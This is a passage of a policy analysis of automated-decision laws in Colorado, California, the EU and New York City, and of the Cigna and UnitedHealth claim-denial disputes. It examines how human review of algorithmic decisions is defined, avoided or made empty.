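The Colorado General Assembly went further than the EU by defining "meaningful human review" in Senate Bill 26-189. The deployer must designate a trained reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it, although the provider doesn't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets.

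Most of the definition's elements correspond to causal power and epistemic access. The requirement to consider primary evidence probably has the best support from research. The Pennsylvania child welfare workers, who noticed when their tool's scores were wrong, had other information about each family, and a reviewer who reads bank statements instead of a score is in a similar position. The ban on defaulting to the output is the only element about how the reviewer reaches a conclusion, and the hardest to verify. Like Article 26, the definition sets no limit on caseload.

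The law requires this review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable," and it leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so people can't sue under it. The Colorado Department of Law also stated in October that the act doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to a summary on Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' analyses. In Colorado, the woman in the housing example could therefore demand a review only if a private organization had decided her claim.

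The Department had to turn the definition into working rules. It issued a first draft in August 2026 and a revised one in October.

**Independence.** In August the Department proposed an "independent reviewer", who should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. The law firm Ogletree notes that this applied only "whenever feasible". Under both drafts, managers must not steer or retaliate against the reviewer. The October draft allows an outside contractor to do the review if the contract bars the deployer from influencing individual decisions. But a contractor who wants the contract renewed may still be reluctant to overturn too many decisions.

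**Training and understanding.** The reviewer's knowledge of the subject has to match the seriousness of the outcome. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the August draft also required training in accuracy and objectivity, in the tool's inputs and limits, and in the subject itself, so that the reviewer could tell when more evidence was worth reading. Under the draft itself, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer that couldn't explain how the system had influenced a decision would breach its duty to inform the person affected. This is a useful indirect check, because an inspector can't see whether a reviewer understands a tool but can ask the company to explain one of its decisions.

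Both drafts bar the reviewer from handing the review to another automated decision tool. The October version permits software that only summarizes, organizes, translates or presents information. The ban on decision tools protects the reviewer's independence, but it may also exclude useful help. In one trial, physicians did better when they saw accuracy ratings from other language models, and such a rating might well count as an automated decision tool. A permitted summary could still mislead the reviewer by leaving out an important document, even if it recommends nothing.

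**Deadlines and records.** The company has ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review. In August the Department also wanted companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible, which matters to someone who may lose an apartment to another tenant within a week. The August draft required companies to record who did the review and when, the reviewer's training, the evidence used, and the reasons for confirming or changing the decision. Those reasons had to address the requester's evidence and couldn't just repeat the tool's general logic.

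The drafts require a company to offer a review only when doing so is commercially reasonable. That depends on the harm, whether it is reversible, the value of the available evidence, the company's size, the cost, the technical feasibility and the availability of reviewers. The drafts presume that a review is reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter, but the company can rebut this by showing that a review is impossible or couldn't change the outcome. Listing the factors is clearer than just saying "commercially reasonable", but no single factor decides the question, and a company can partly control the availability of reviewers by training only a few.

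The Department adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that declines a review as commercially unreasonable must support its decision with specific evidence. Harm, cost, feasibility and the availability of qualified staff remain among the factors. The rules take effect only after further formal steps, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI restricts enforcement for now, as Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports.

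At the Department's hearing in October, people still disagreed about what makes a review meaningful. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes a debate over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Changed outcomes are a poor measure, though they are easy to count. A reviewer who carefully confirms a correct refusal has done the job, and a company could reach any required reversal rate by reversing the decisions that cost it least to reverse.

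The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, had suggested another test in its comments on which decisions the law should cover. It wanted the Department to ask whether the person has the practical ability and authority to override the system, "not whether they routinely do so". The Chamber is right that frequent agreement with the system proves nothing by itself. But its test checks only whether the person can change the decision, so an official who could override every score but never looks at a file would pass.

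### One clause written twice

Suppose a legislator wants someone to check every refusal of housing benefit. As a rule, the clause might be:

> A reviewer must spend at least five minutes on each case before a refusal takes effect.

As a standard, it might be:

> A reviewer must carry out a meaningful review of each case before a refusal takes effect.

The rule usefully limits caseloads. An agency that refuses 1,000 claims a day would need more than 83 hours of review each day, or 11 people working eight-hour days. If it employs only two reviewers, an inspector can tell from the payroll that something is wrong.

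But five minutes is the wrong length for most files. An official can confirm in thirty seconds that an application lacks a signature, but might need an hour to check a self-employed applicant's accounts. The minimum is also likely to become the normal time, because the agency has no legal reason to pay officials to spend longer. If officials open ten files at once and wait five minutes, the legislator can require them to open one at a time. Officials might then look at their phones while they wait, and the legislator can respond by requiring activity on the screen. Each amendment makes the clause longer and adds a requirement that officials can appear to meet without reviewing the file.

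A standard of meaningful review can apply to both files, since thirty seconds can be enough to check a missing signature but not a set of accounts. But someone has to judge what is meaningful in each case, and a regulator will only look at a few. If the agency produces a training certificate, a working override button and a paragraph of reasons, the regulator has to show that the official still didn't think about the case.

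Businesses that want to comply also need to know what counts as compliance, and in Colorado they have complained that this is unclear. The Department said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the phrase was undefined and wouldn't bind later enforcers, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. The request for more time wasn't unreasonable, since the Department adopted those rules six weeks before the law's effective date. Crenshaw also objected that several of the detailed provisions were unworkable or went beyond the statute. Companies can be right to object both to a vague standard and to a rigid rule, so whoever drafts the law may face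 valid objections either way.

Another industry argument, made by the technology trade association CCIA (2026), is that giving people a right to review of routine decisions would spread staff thinly and leave less time for those who had lost something important. This fits the evidence on attention and is a good reason to limit mandatory review to serious cases. But the statute already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions that don't materially affect someone's access to a job, a home or a service, so the dispute is about exactly which decisions to exclude.

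Colorado combines the two forms. The statute contains the standard, and the drafts added deadlines, records and lists of factors. The company also has to prove that a review would be commercially unreasonable, so the vagueness of that phrase hurts the company rather than the applicant. The combination is probably better than either clause alone, but enforcement could still favor the deadlines and records, which are much easier to check than the quality of a review.

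### Review, involvement and intervention

American laws and bills use several words for what a human overseer does, and the words differ in meaning. "Review" usually means examining an output or a decision, and can happen after the decision has taken effect. "Involvement" suggests taking part in making the decision. "Intervention" suggests stepping in to change or stop something, which an overseer may never need to do.

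Even within Colorado, the law uses these words in different ways. The rules under the older Colorado Privacy Act treat processing as solely automated when there is no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention. They also distinguish processing that a human has merely reviewed from processing with human involvement, which requires someone to consider the data or the output meaningfully and to have the authority to change the result. If a person asks to opt out of certain automated decisions, such as one about a loan, the company can refuse when a human was involved, but not when a human only reviewed the output.

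The 2026 law gives "review" a much more demanding meaning, close to what the privacy rules call "involvement," and lets people request it after a decision goes against them. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, compared the two laws and found that how independently a system acts doesn't affect whether the newer one covers it. Having a human reviewer therefore doesn't automatically exempt a company, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) also points out.

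California's regulations for automated decisions start to apply on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California's regulations don't cover a decision if a human is involved enough that the technology hasn't replaced human decision-making. A loan officer's review of a file and its score could therefore exempt a decision from California's rules but not from Colorado's.

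## How can a company avoid the duty altogether?

A company doesn't have to provide a meaningful review if the law requiring one doesn't apply. Several of the main tests for whether such a law applies depend on how much a person contributes to the decision. A company can therefore try to escape the law by adding a reviewer who does very little, or by calling the system's decision a "recommendation" that a person then adopts.

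Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job, and an AI tool ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 20, interviews five people and hires one. Nobody opens the other 380. The employer maintains that the tool only makes recommendations and that a human makes the decision. That is a fair account of how the successful applicant got the job, but the 380 applicants whose applications went unread lost their chance because of the ranking alone. Five laws could apply to them, depending on where they and the employer are, and each has a different test for what it covers.

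### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, read literally, is easy to avoid because it restricts only "solely" automated decisions. A German dispute showed how two companies could avoid it together. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company, estimates how likely people are to repay a debt and supplies the scores to banks. A lender refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the woman couldn't get a full explanation from either company.

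The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another announce the refusal.

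The ruling did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, while a bank that weighs the score against several other facts may not. The bank itself reports how it uses the score, and its staff may not know how much the score affects their decisions. The Beijing clinicians who denied that AI had misled them were presumably sincere. A bank's assurance that its loan officers use their own judgment is therefore weak evidence, even if everyone at the bank believes it.

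In the hiring example, Article 22 very probably covers the 380 applicants whose files nobody opened. Choosing to stop at 20 is different from considering a person's application. The GDPR's preamble also lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what the article addresses. The top 20 have a weaker claim because the recruiter read their files. They would have to argue that the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking anyway.

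### Replacing a human decision in California

California's privacy regulator started with a broader test. Its draft regulations of November 2024 covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, including by producing a score that a person used as a key factor. The draft would have covered the recruiter's use of the ranking.

Several businesses told the regulator that the draft could be read to cover almost any common business software, including spreadsheets, calculators and databases, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the regulator to be cautious. In May 2025 the regulator narrowed the definition to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and in July its board approved the regulations 5–0. The timing suggests that the criticism had an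 effect, and Faegre Drinker describe the revision as following it, but this doesn't show which critics persuaded the board, or whether it gave in to pressure or agreed with them.

Under the final text, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output "without human involvement". For a person to count as involved, they must

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
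- review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

Consumer groups warned that companies would escape the regulations by putting a nominal reviewer at the end of an automated process. On paper, the three conditions rule that out, because someone who only clicks "approve" hasn't analyzed anything. The conditions overlap considerably with Colorado's definition of meaningful review, but in California a company that meets them is exempt from the rules on automated decisions.

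The conditions also don't depend on whether the reviewer catches errors. The NHS breast screening readers would probably have counted as involved, even though they overlooked most of the cancers their tool missed.

A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a company that gives its reviewers knowledge, evidence and authority has already done much of what an oversight duty is for, and that exempting it gives other companies a reason to do the same. But the company decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. If it concludes that it has, it doesn't have to tell applicants that it uses the technology, and applicants who don't know are unlikely to challenge that conclusion.

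In the hiring example, nobody reviewed the 380 files, so the employer used the tool without human involvement and the regulations should apply to those rejections from January 2027. But as Zweifel-Keegan explains, the regulations cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. A covered business must normally let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a human, unless it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The applicant ranked 200th might therefore receive a notice and be able to ask how the tool worked, but have no right to ask a person to look at the application.

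### The AI Act's filter

The AI Act classifies a system first by its purpose. Recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses, regardless of how many files a recruiter opens. But Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own system is not high-risk even though its use is listed. To qualify for this exception, often called a filter, the system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must meet one of four conditions.

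| Condition | A possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by the job they are for |
| It improves the result of work a person has finished | Correcting the grammar of a letter a recruiter has written |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the finding | Flagging that one recruiter marks much more harshly than usual |
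| It prepares for an assessment | Translating résumés |

The filter keeps minor tools out of the strictest rules, and the provider usually knows best what its system does. But the provider also has a financial interest in having its system classed as minor. A company selling a tool that ranks job applicants might prefer to describe it as "preparing" the recruiter's assessment.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 would make that difficult. According to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), the exception is narrow under the draft and depends more on what a system does than on how the provider presents it. A provider can't use the exception for a system that profiles people. It also can't split an AI agent into small tasks and claim that each is minor, because the Commission would judge the combined system. A general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help if the provider's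 marketing or technical examples make those uses foreseeable.

A provider that relies on the filter has to document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version. Keeping it was probably more important than it looks, because a regulator can check the list of companies that have exempted themselves and question the doubtful ones. Without registration, the regulator would have no easy way to find them.

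Ranking 400 people by how well they are likely to do a job almost certainly counts as profiling, so the provider of the employer's tool couldn't rely on the filter. The tool would be high-risk for all 400 applicants, including the 20 whose files the recruiter read. The duties would start on 2 December 2027, unless the Act's exemption for systems already on the market covered the tool. If the employer had instead configured a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the employer might become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties.

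### New York City's missing audits

New York City has the longest experience of letting employers decide whether a law on hiring tools covers them. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law doesn't require a human reviewer, but it applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

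Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how much of this the public could see. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Each of the other employers may have broken the law, not used such tools, or decided that its tools didn't carry enough weight to be covered. The researchers could not tell from outside which was true, and called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

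In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, published a review of enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Most applicants couldn't have complained, because they had no way of knowing that a tool had ranked them.

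The 17 cases are stronger evidence of non-compliance than the missing reports, though the auditors called them potential cases. Data on 32 companies also can't establish how common violations are across the city. Together, the two reviews are good evidence that the city could not find out who was following its law.

The ranking was the only criterion for the 380 applicants, so New York's law should cover it. But an employer could easily change its formula to give the AI score 30% of the total and education and experience 35% each, and the score would then no longer outweigh every other criterion. The score could still decide almost every case if nearly all applicants had the required degree and similar experience, because they would get similar marks for both and differ mainly in their AI scores.

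### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado's law applies if a tool "materially influences" a decision, even one that a person makes. The Colorado General Assembly defined the phrase to mean that the output is more than a *de minimis* (negligible) factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options.

Companies therefore had an incentive to argue that their tools' outputs were negligible. In July 2026 CCIA complained that the threshold was much lower than California's and asked the Colorado Department of Law to tighten it. In August the department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible definitions of "de minimis". Under the first, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it was de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor". A factor could fall short of "substantial"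 if other information played a significantly larger role.

Suppose a manager interviews two finalists, prefers one mostly because of the interviews, and is slightly reassured by that person's higher AI score. The first definition would probably cover the score, while the second might not. Lawyers at the privacy blog Byte Back (2026) judged that, given how companies use these tools today, the second would make it easier to argue that a tool falls outside the law. The Department chose the second in October. Crenshaw welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) noted that it was closer to California's approach.

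The second definition is somewhat odd because it treats every factor that isn't substantial as negligible, when many factors are in between. But it has some support in the statute, which separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses". If de minimis meant only trivial, the legislature would have excluded trivial uses twice.

The Department combined the narrower definition with a presumption that makes the definition harder to exploit. Under its drafts, the Department would presume material influence if a tool produced a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person; the decision-maker saw the output, or somebody used it to screen what the decision-maker saw; and the decision was consistent with the output. The company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently analyzed other substantial information and had the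 expertise and authority to decide on that basis. According to Mondaq, the factors in the October draft also included whether the company instructed staff in internal documents to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the tool used data that a person couldn't reasonably review.

Crenshaw argued that the presumption confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger it, so a company could come under suspicion because its tool and its reviewer were both right.

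The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a tool and a recruiter each judge correctly whether an applicant is qualified 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time even if the recruiter never looks at the tool's output. If the recruiter looks at the output but ignores it, the presumption would apply in every case where they agree, and it would be wrong each time.

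But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. If the attorney general had to prove that a score had influenced a recruiter, most cases would fail for the same reasons that automation bias is hard to prove. The company knows what its recruiter read and how long it took, and can record both. Keeping that record burdens careful companies as well as careless ones, but it still seems fairer to ask the company for evidence than to ask a rejected applicant or a regulator, neither of whom was there.

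When the Department adopted the rules in November, it seems to have dropped the requirement that the decision match the output. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes a version in which the presumption arises once the employer has reviewed the score or ranking. Evidence for the employer now includes a decision that departs from the output and proof that the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. If this is the adopted version, agreeing with the output no longer counts against a company by itself, which partly answers Crenshaw, but the presumption covers more decisions than before.

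The drafts also addressed attempts to relabel a tool or move it to another company. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example in the October draft where a tool ranks applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without numerical scores, and the presumption still applies. An employer that hires from a shortlist produced by a staffing firm's tool remains responsible. In SCHUFA, where the work was similarly divided, the court instead applied Article 22 to the company that produced the score.

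The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) considers a very similar case, in which a manager with several hundred applicants mostly interviews those with the highest scores. It concludes that the rankings may have materially influenced the outcome even though a human made the final decision. It is hard to see what evidence the employer could offer in rebuttal for the 380 unread applications. The employer would have a much better case if the tool had ranked an applicant third and the recruiter had rejected them after an interview.

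An employer that wrongly decides it is outside Colorado's law doesn't risk much at first. Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give the employer 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if the violation can be corrected and wasn't knowing or repeated.

### If the recruiter opens every file

Now suppose the employer's lawyers recommend that the recruiter open all 400 files, with the AI ranking on the screen, and spend about 30 seconds on each. This takes three hours and twenty minutes, and the employer can now truthfully say that a person looked at every application.

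| Law | Nobody opens the 380 lower-ranked files | The recruiter opens every file for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Very probably applies | Depends on whether the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking |
| California's regulations | Apply, if the business is large enough | Don't apply if 30 seconds is enough to "review and analyze" the file |
| EU AI Act | Applies from December 2027 | Applies from December 2027 |
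| New York City's law | Applies | Applies only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion, or overrules the recruiter's view |
| Colorado's law | Applies | Presumed to apply, unless the employer proves an independent review |

The change could let the employer claim that it falls outside three of the five laws. It makes no difference under the AI Act, because the recruiter's actions don't affect whether the tool is high-risk. In Colorado it helps only if the employer can show that 30 seconds was long enough, which might be true for a cashier's job with two essential requirements but is hard to believe for an engineer's.

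A test based on the system's purpose is therefore harder to avoid by rearranging staff. Its disadvantage is that it treats careful and careless employers alike, so an employer can't reduce its obligations by giving recruiters more time.

### Evasion and lawful exemptions

Some companies stay outside these laws without evading them. A second employer in California might also have a recruiter open all 400 files, but allow ten minutes for each, or about 67 hours in total. If the recruiter has the right knowledge and authority, this employer is relying on the exemption as the regulator intended.

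The first employer, by contrast, hasn't met the conditions if 30 seconds isn't enough to analyze an application. In that case the regulations still apply and it is breaking them, even if it believes it has found a way around them. Yet both employers would say that a recruiter reviews every application, and an outsider would need time records or interviews with staff to tell them apart. For the same reason, we shouldn't call the New York employers without published audits evaders. The evidence shows that few audits were visible, and evasion is only one possible reason.

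There are good arguments for keeping a law's scope narrow. If it covered every tool that contributed to a decision, an employer might have to send notices because somebody sorted applicants by surname in a spreadsheet. Applicants would receive so many notices that they would probably stop reading them, and small firms would pay for advice about software that harms nobody. CCIA also warned that Colorado's broad wording could discourage innovation and leave companies with conflicting obligations in different states.

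But a law can exclude spreadsheets without a test as narrow as California's. Colorado's law lists tools it doesn't cover, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. It also excludes tools that only summarize, organize or translate information for a person. A legislature can exempt all of these and still cover an AI system that ranks people. So while the complaint about spreadsheets was a good reason to amend California's first draft, it was a weak reason to exempt scoring tools whenever a person takes part in the decision.

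Lists of exempt tools also create loopholes. Colorado's law doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot if its terms of use prohibit using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. A provider can easily write such terms. As worded, the exemption ends once a recruiter sets the chatbot up to rank applicants, but the provider and the employer may not know that this has happened. Barnes & Thornburg warns that individual managers may already be using ChatGPT or Copilot for such tasks without telling anyone.

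The Chamber wanted Colorado to go further and exclude any tool that applies fixed criteria set by people, such as a minimum grade, because such a tool exercises no discretion. An employer can use a minimum grade to reject 380 people without anyone reading their applications, just as it can with a ranking. But the employer chose that criterion itself and can explain it in one sentence, and a rejected applicant can check whether they met it. All of this is much harder with a score that a model computed from an entire résumé.

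## How can a company comply on paper while the review changes nothing?

A company that can't avoid an oversight requirement can still satisfy its wording with reviews that have little or no effect on decisions. Some of the best-documented examples of this paper compliance come from American health insurance. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, whether or not the insurer uses AI.

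### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The insurer Cigna had listed the illnesses for which it would cover each test and procedure. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared claims with the list. If the diagnosis didn't match, the system marked the claim for denial, and a doctor who reviewed claims for Cigna signed off the denial in a batch with others. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

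According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At the average pace, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about five years.

Cigna disputes much of this. It told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The trade publication Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, reported the company's position that a physician reviews each claim individually, that Cigna sends no more than 50 at a time, and that these denials amount to less than 1% of all claims. The patients who later sued Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that its doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands.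 In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides summarized their cases, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". On its fact page, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes without AI, and compares it to what Medicare does. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference, since the doctor has the same job either way. The comparison with Medicare is a better argument, because checking a code against a list is quick and doesn't require a medical degree, but ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for wrong coding, not on medical grounds. In its letters,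 Cigna called a treatment "not medically necessary" and included a doctor's signature, so a patient could reasonably assume a doctor had thought about the case.

One such letter went to a Maryland physician whose $350 blood test had found a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after he took it. The second doctor apparently looked at his records, so a closer review doesn't guarantee a better decision.

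The patients' lawsuit in California is still undecided. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the denied benefits, along with the claims of three patients whose cases Cigna said had not gone through PxDx. He let other patients argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. On 30 October, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the schedule the parties proposed, Cigna has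 until January 2027 to oppose the request.

### What an empty review saves

If Cigna's documents are accurate, the time its doctors spent on these denials is easy to work out, and so is the time that a short individual review would have taken:

- 300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours
- 300,000 claims × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes, or 25,000 hours.

One doctor working 40 hours a week could finish 100 hours of review in two and a half weeks, while 25,000 hours would keep about 72 doctors busy for the full two months. Assuming a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the difference of 24,900 hours is worth about $3.7 million, or a little over $12 a claim.

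The larger saving comes from claims the company would otherwise have paid. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the creation of PxDx, explained that Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them.

In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. A company presentation estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have exceeded that saving, so PxDx made it worthwhile to deny claims that had previously been too small to contest.

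At $150 an hour, however, a five-minute review would have cost only $12.50, so Cigna could have paid for one and still saved most of the $135. Muney objected that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. A real review might also have reversed some of the denials. Cigna had little reason to expect patients to expose its mistakes, since it estimated in one document that only 5% would appeal.

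### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a fractured leg and ankle, received about 19 days of rehabilitation before UnitedHealth stopped paying. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgment.

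HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the complaint alleges only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and about 90% of those appeals succeeded. The "90% error rate" quoted on social media comes from the lawsuit and covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't measure errors across all denials. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed, and we would know very little about the other 99,800 denials. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, though the sickest may be the least able to.

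A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum said the lawsuit has no merit. The spokesperson said the tool is "used as a guide" to inform families and caregivers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The court has thrown out several claims under state law because federal law overrides them. The remaining contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on insurance claims. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a claims review that they didn't receive. On this theory, even a member whose denial was medically correct could have lost money.

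In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a defense and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The defense rests on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The court hasn't yet ruled on whether the tool replaced doctors.

### How a company can empty a review

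The simplest way is to give reviewers too many cases. Suppose the housing agency expects an official to clear 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. Agreeing with the AI system's score takes a click, but overriding it takes 20 minutes because the official has to find evidence and write down reasons. That is the time allotted for about eight cases, so the official can keep up only by agreeing almost every time, even if no manager asks for that. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload but doesn't specify a number.

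A target can have the same effect even when a reviewer has plenty of time. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that UnitedHealth managers told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who approved even one extra day would miss it. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee could give one patient five more days only by taking five days from others. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Cigna's monthly scorecards were milder. They showed medical directors how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave the doctors a reason to work fast and no credit for finding a mistake.

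Approval can also be the default. When a doctor signs 50 denials with one electronic signature, disagreeing with one means stopping to find and remove it, so a distracted or tired doctor denies the claim. AI agents that ask a person to approve one action after another create a similar temptation to approve without checking.

Reviewers can't find much wrong with a decision if they see only the information the system used. The doctor treating the Maryland physician had ordered the blood test because of persistent bone pain. A reviewer who compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code can confirm that they don't match, but can't learn why the doctor wanted the test. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender. Cigna's list of what its doctors look at (the codes, the policy and "other basic information") doesn't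 mention the patient's medical record.

Finally, the reviewer may lack the authority to change anything. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, as the EDPS notes. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS adds that reviewers with formal authority may be afraid to use it in case the system was right. If an official who wrongly overrides a score has to explain the mistake, but one who wrongly agrees can blame the software, agreeing is safer. Requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't always deter overrides, though, since the Pennsylvania child welfare workers needed it and still overrode wrong scores.

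A company may have sincere, ordinary reasons for each of these arrangements, but those reasons don't make the review any more effective. Batches and fixed lists speed up payment as well as refusal, and Cigna says it created PxDx to approve routine claims faster. Performance targets can stop one nurse from being far more generous than another.

### Why the records look alike

Suppose two officials each review 1,000 benefit refusals, of which 20 are wrong. The first reads every file and overrides 15 refusals, 12 that were wrong and three that were correct. The second reads none of the files and overrides 15 refusals at random, because agreeing with every refusal would look suspicious.

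| | Official who reads every file | Official who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions signed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement with the system | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 11 | About 34, on average |

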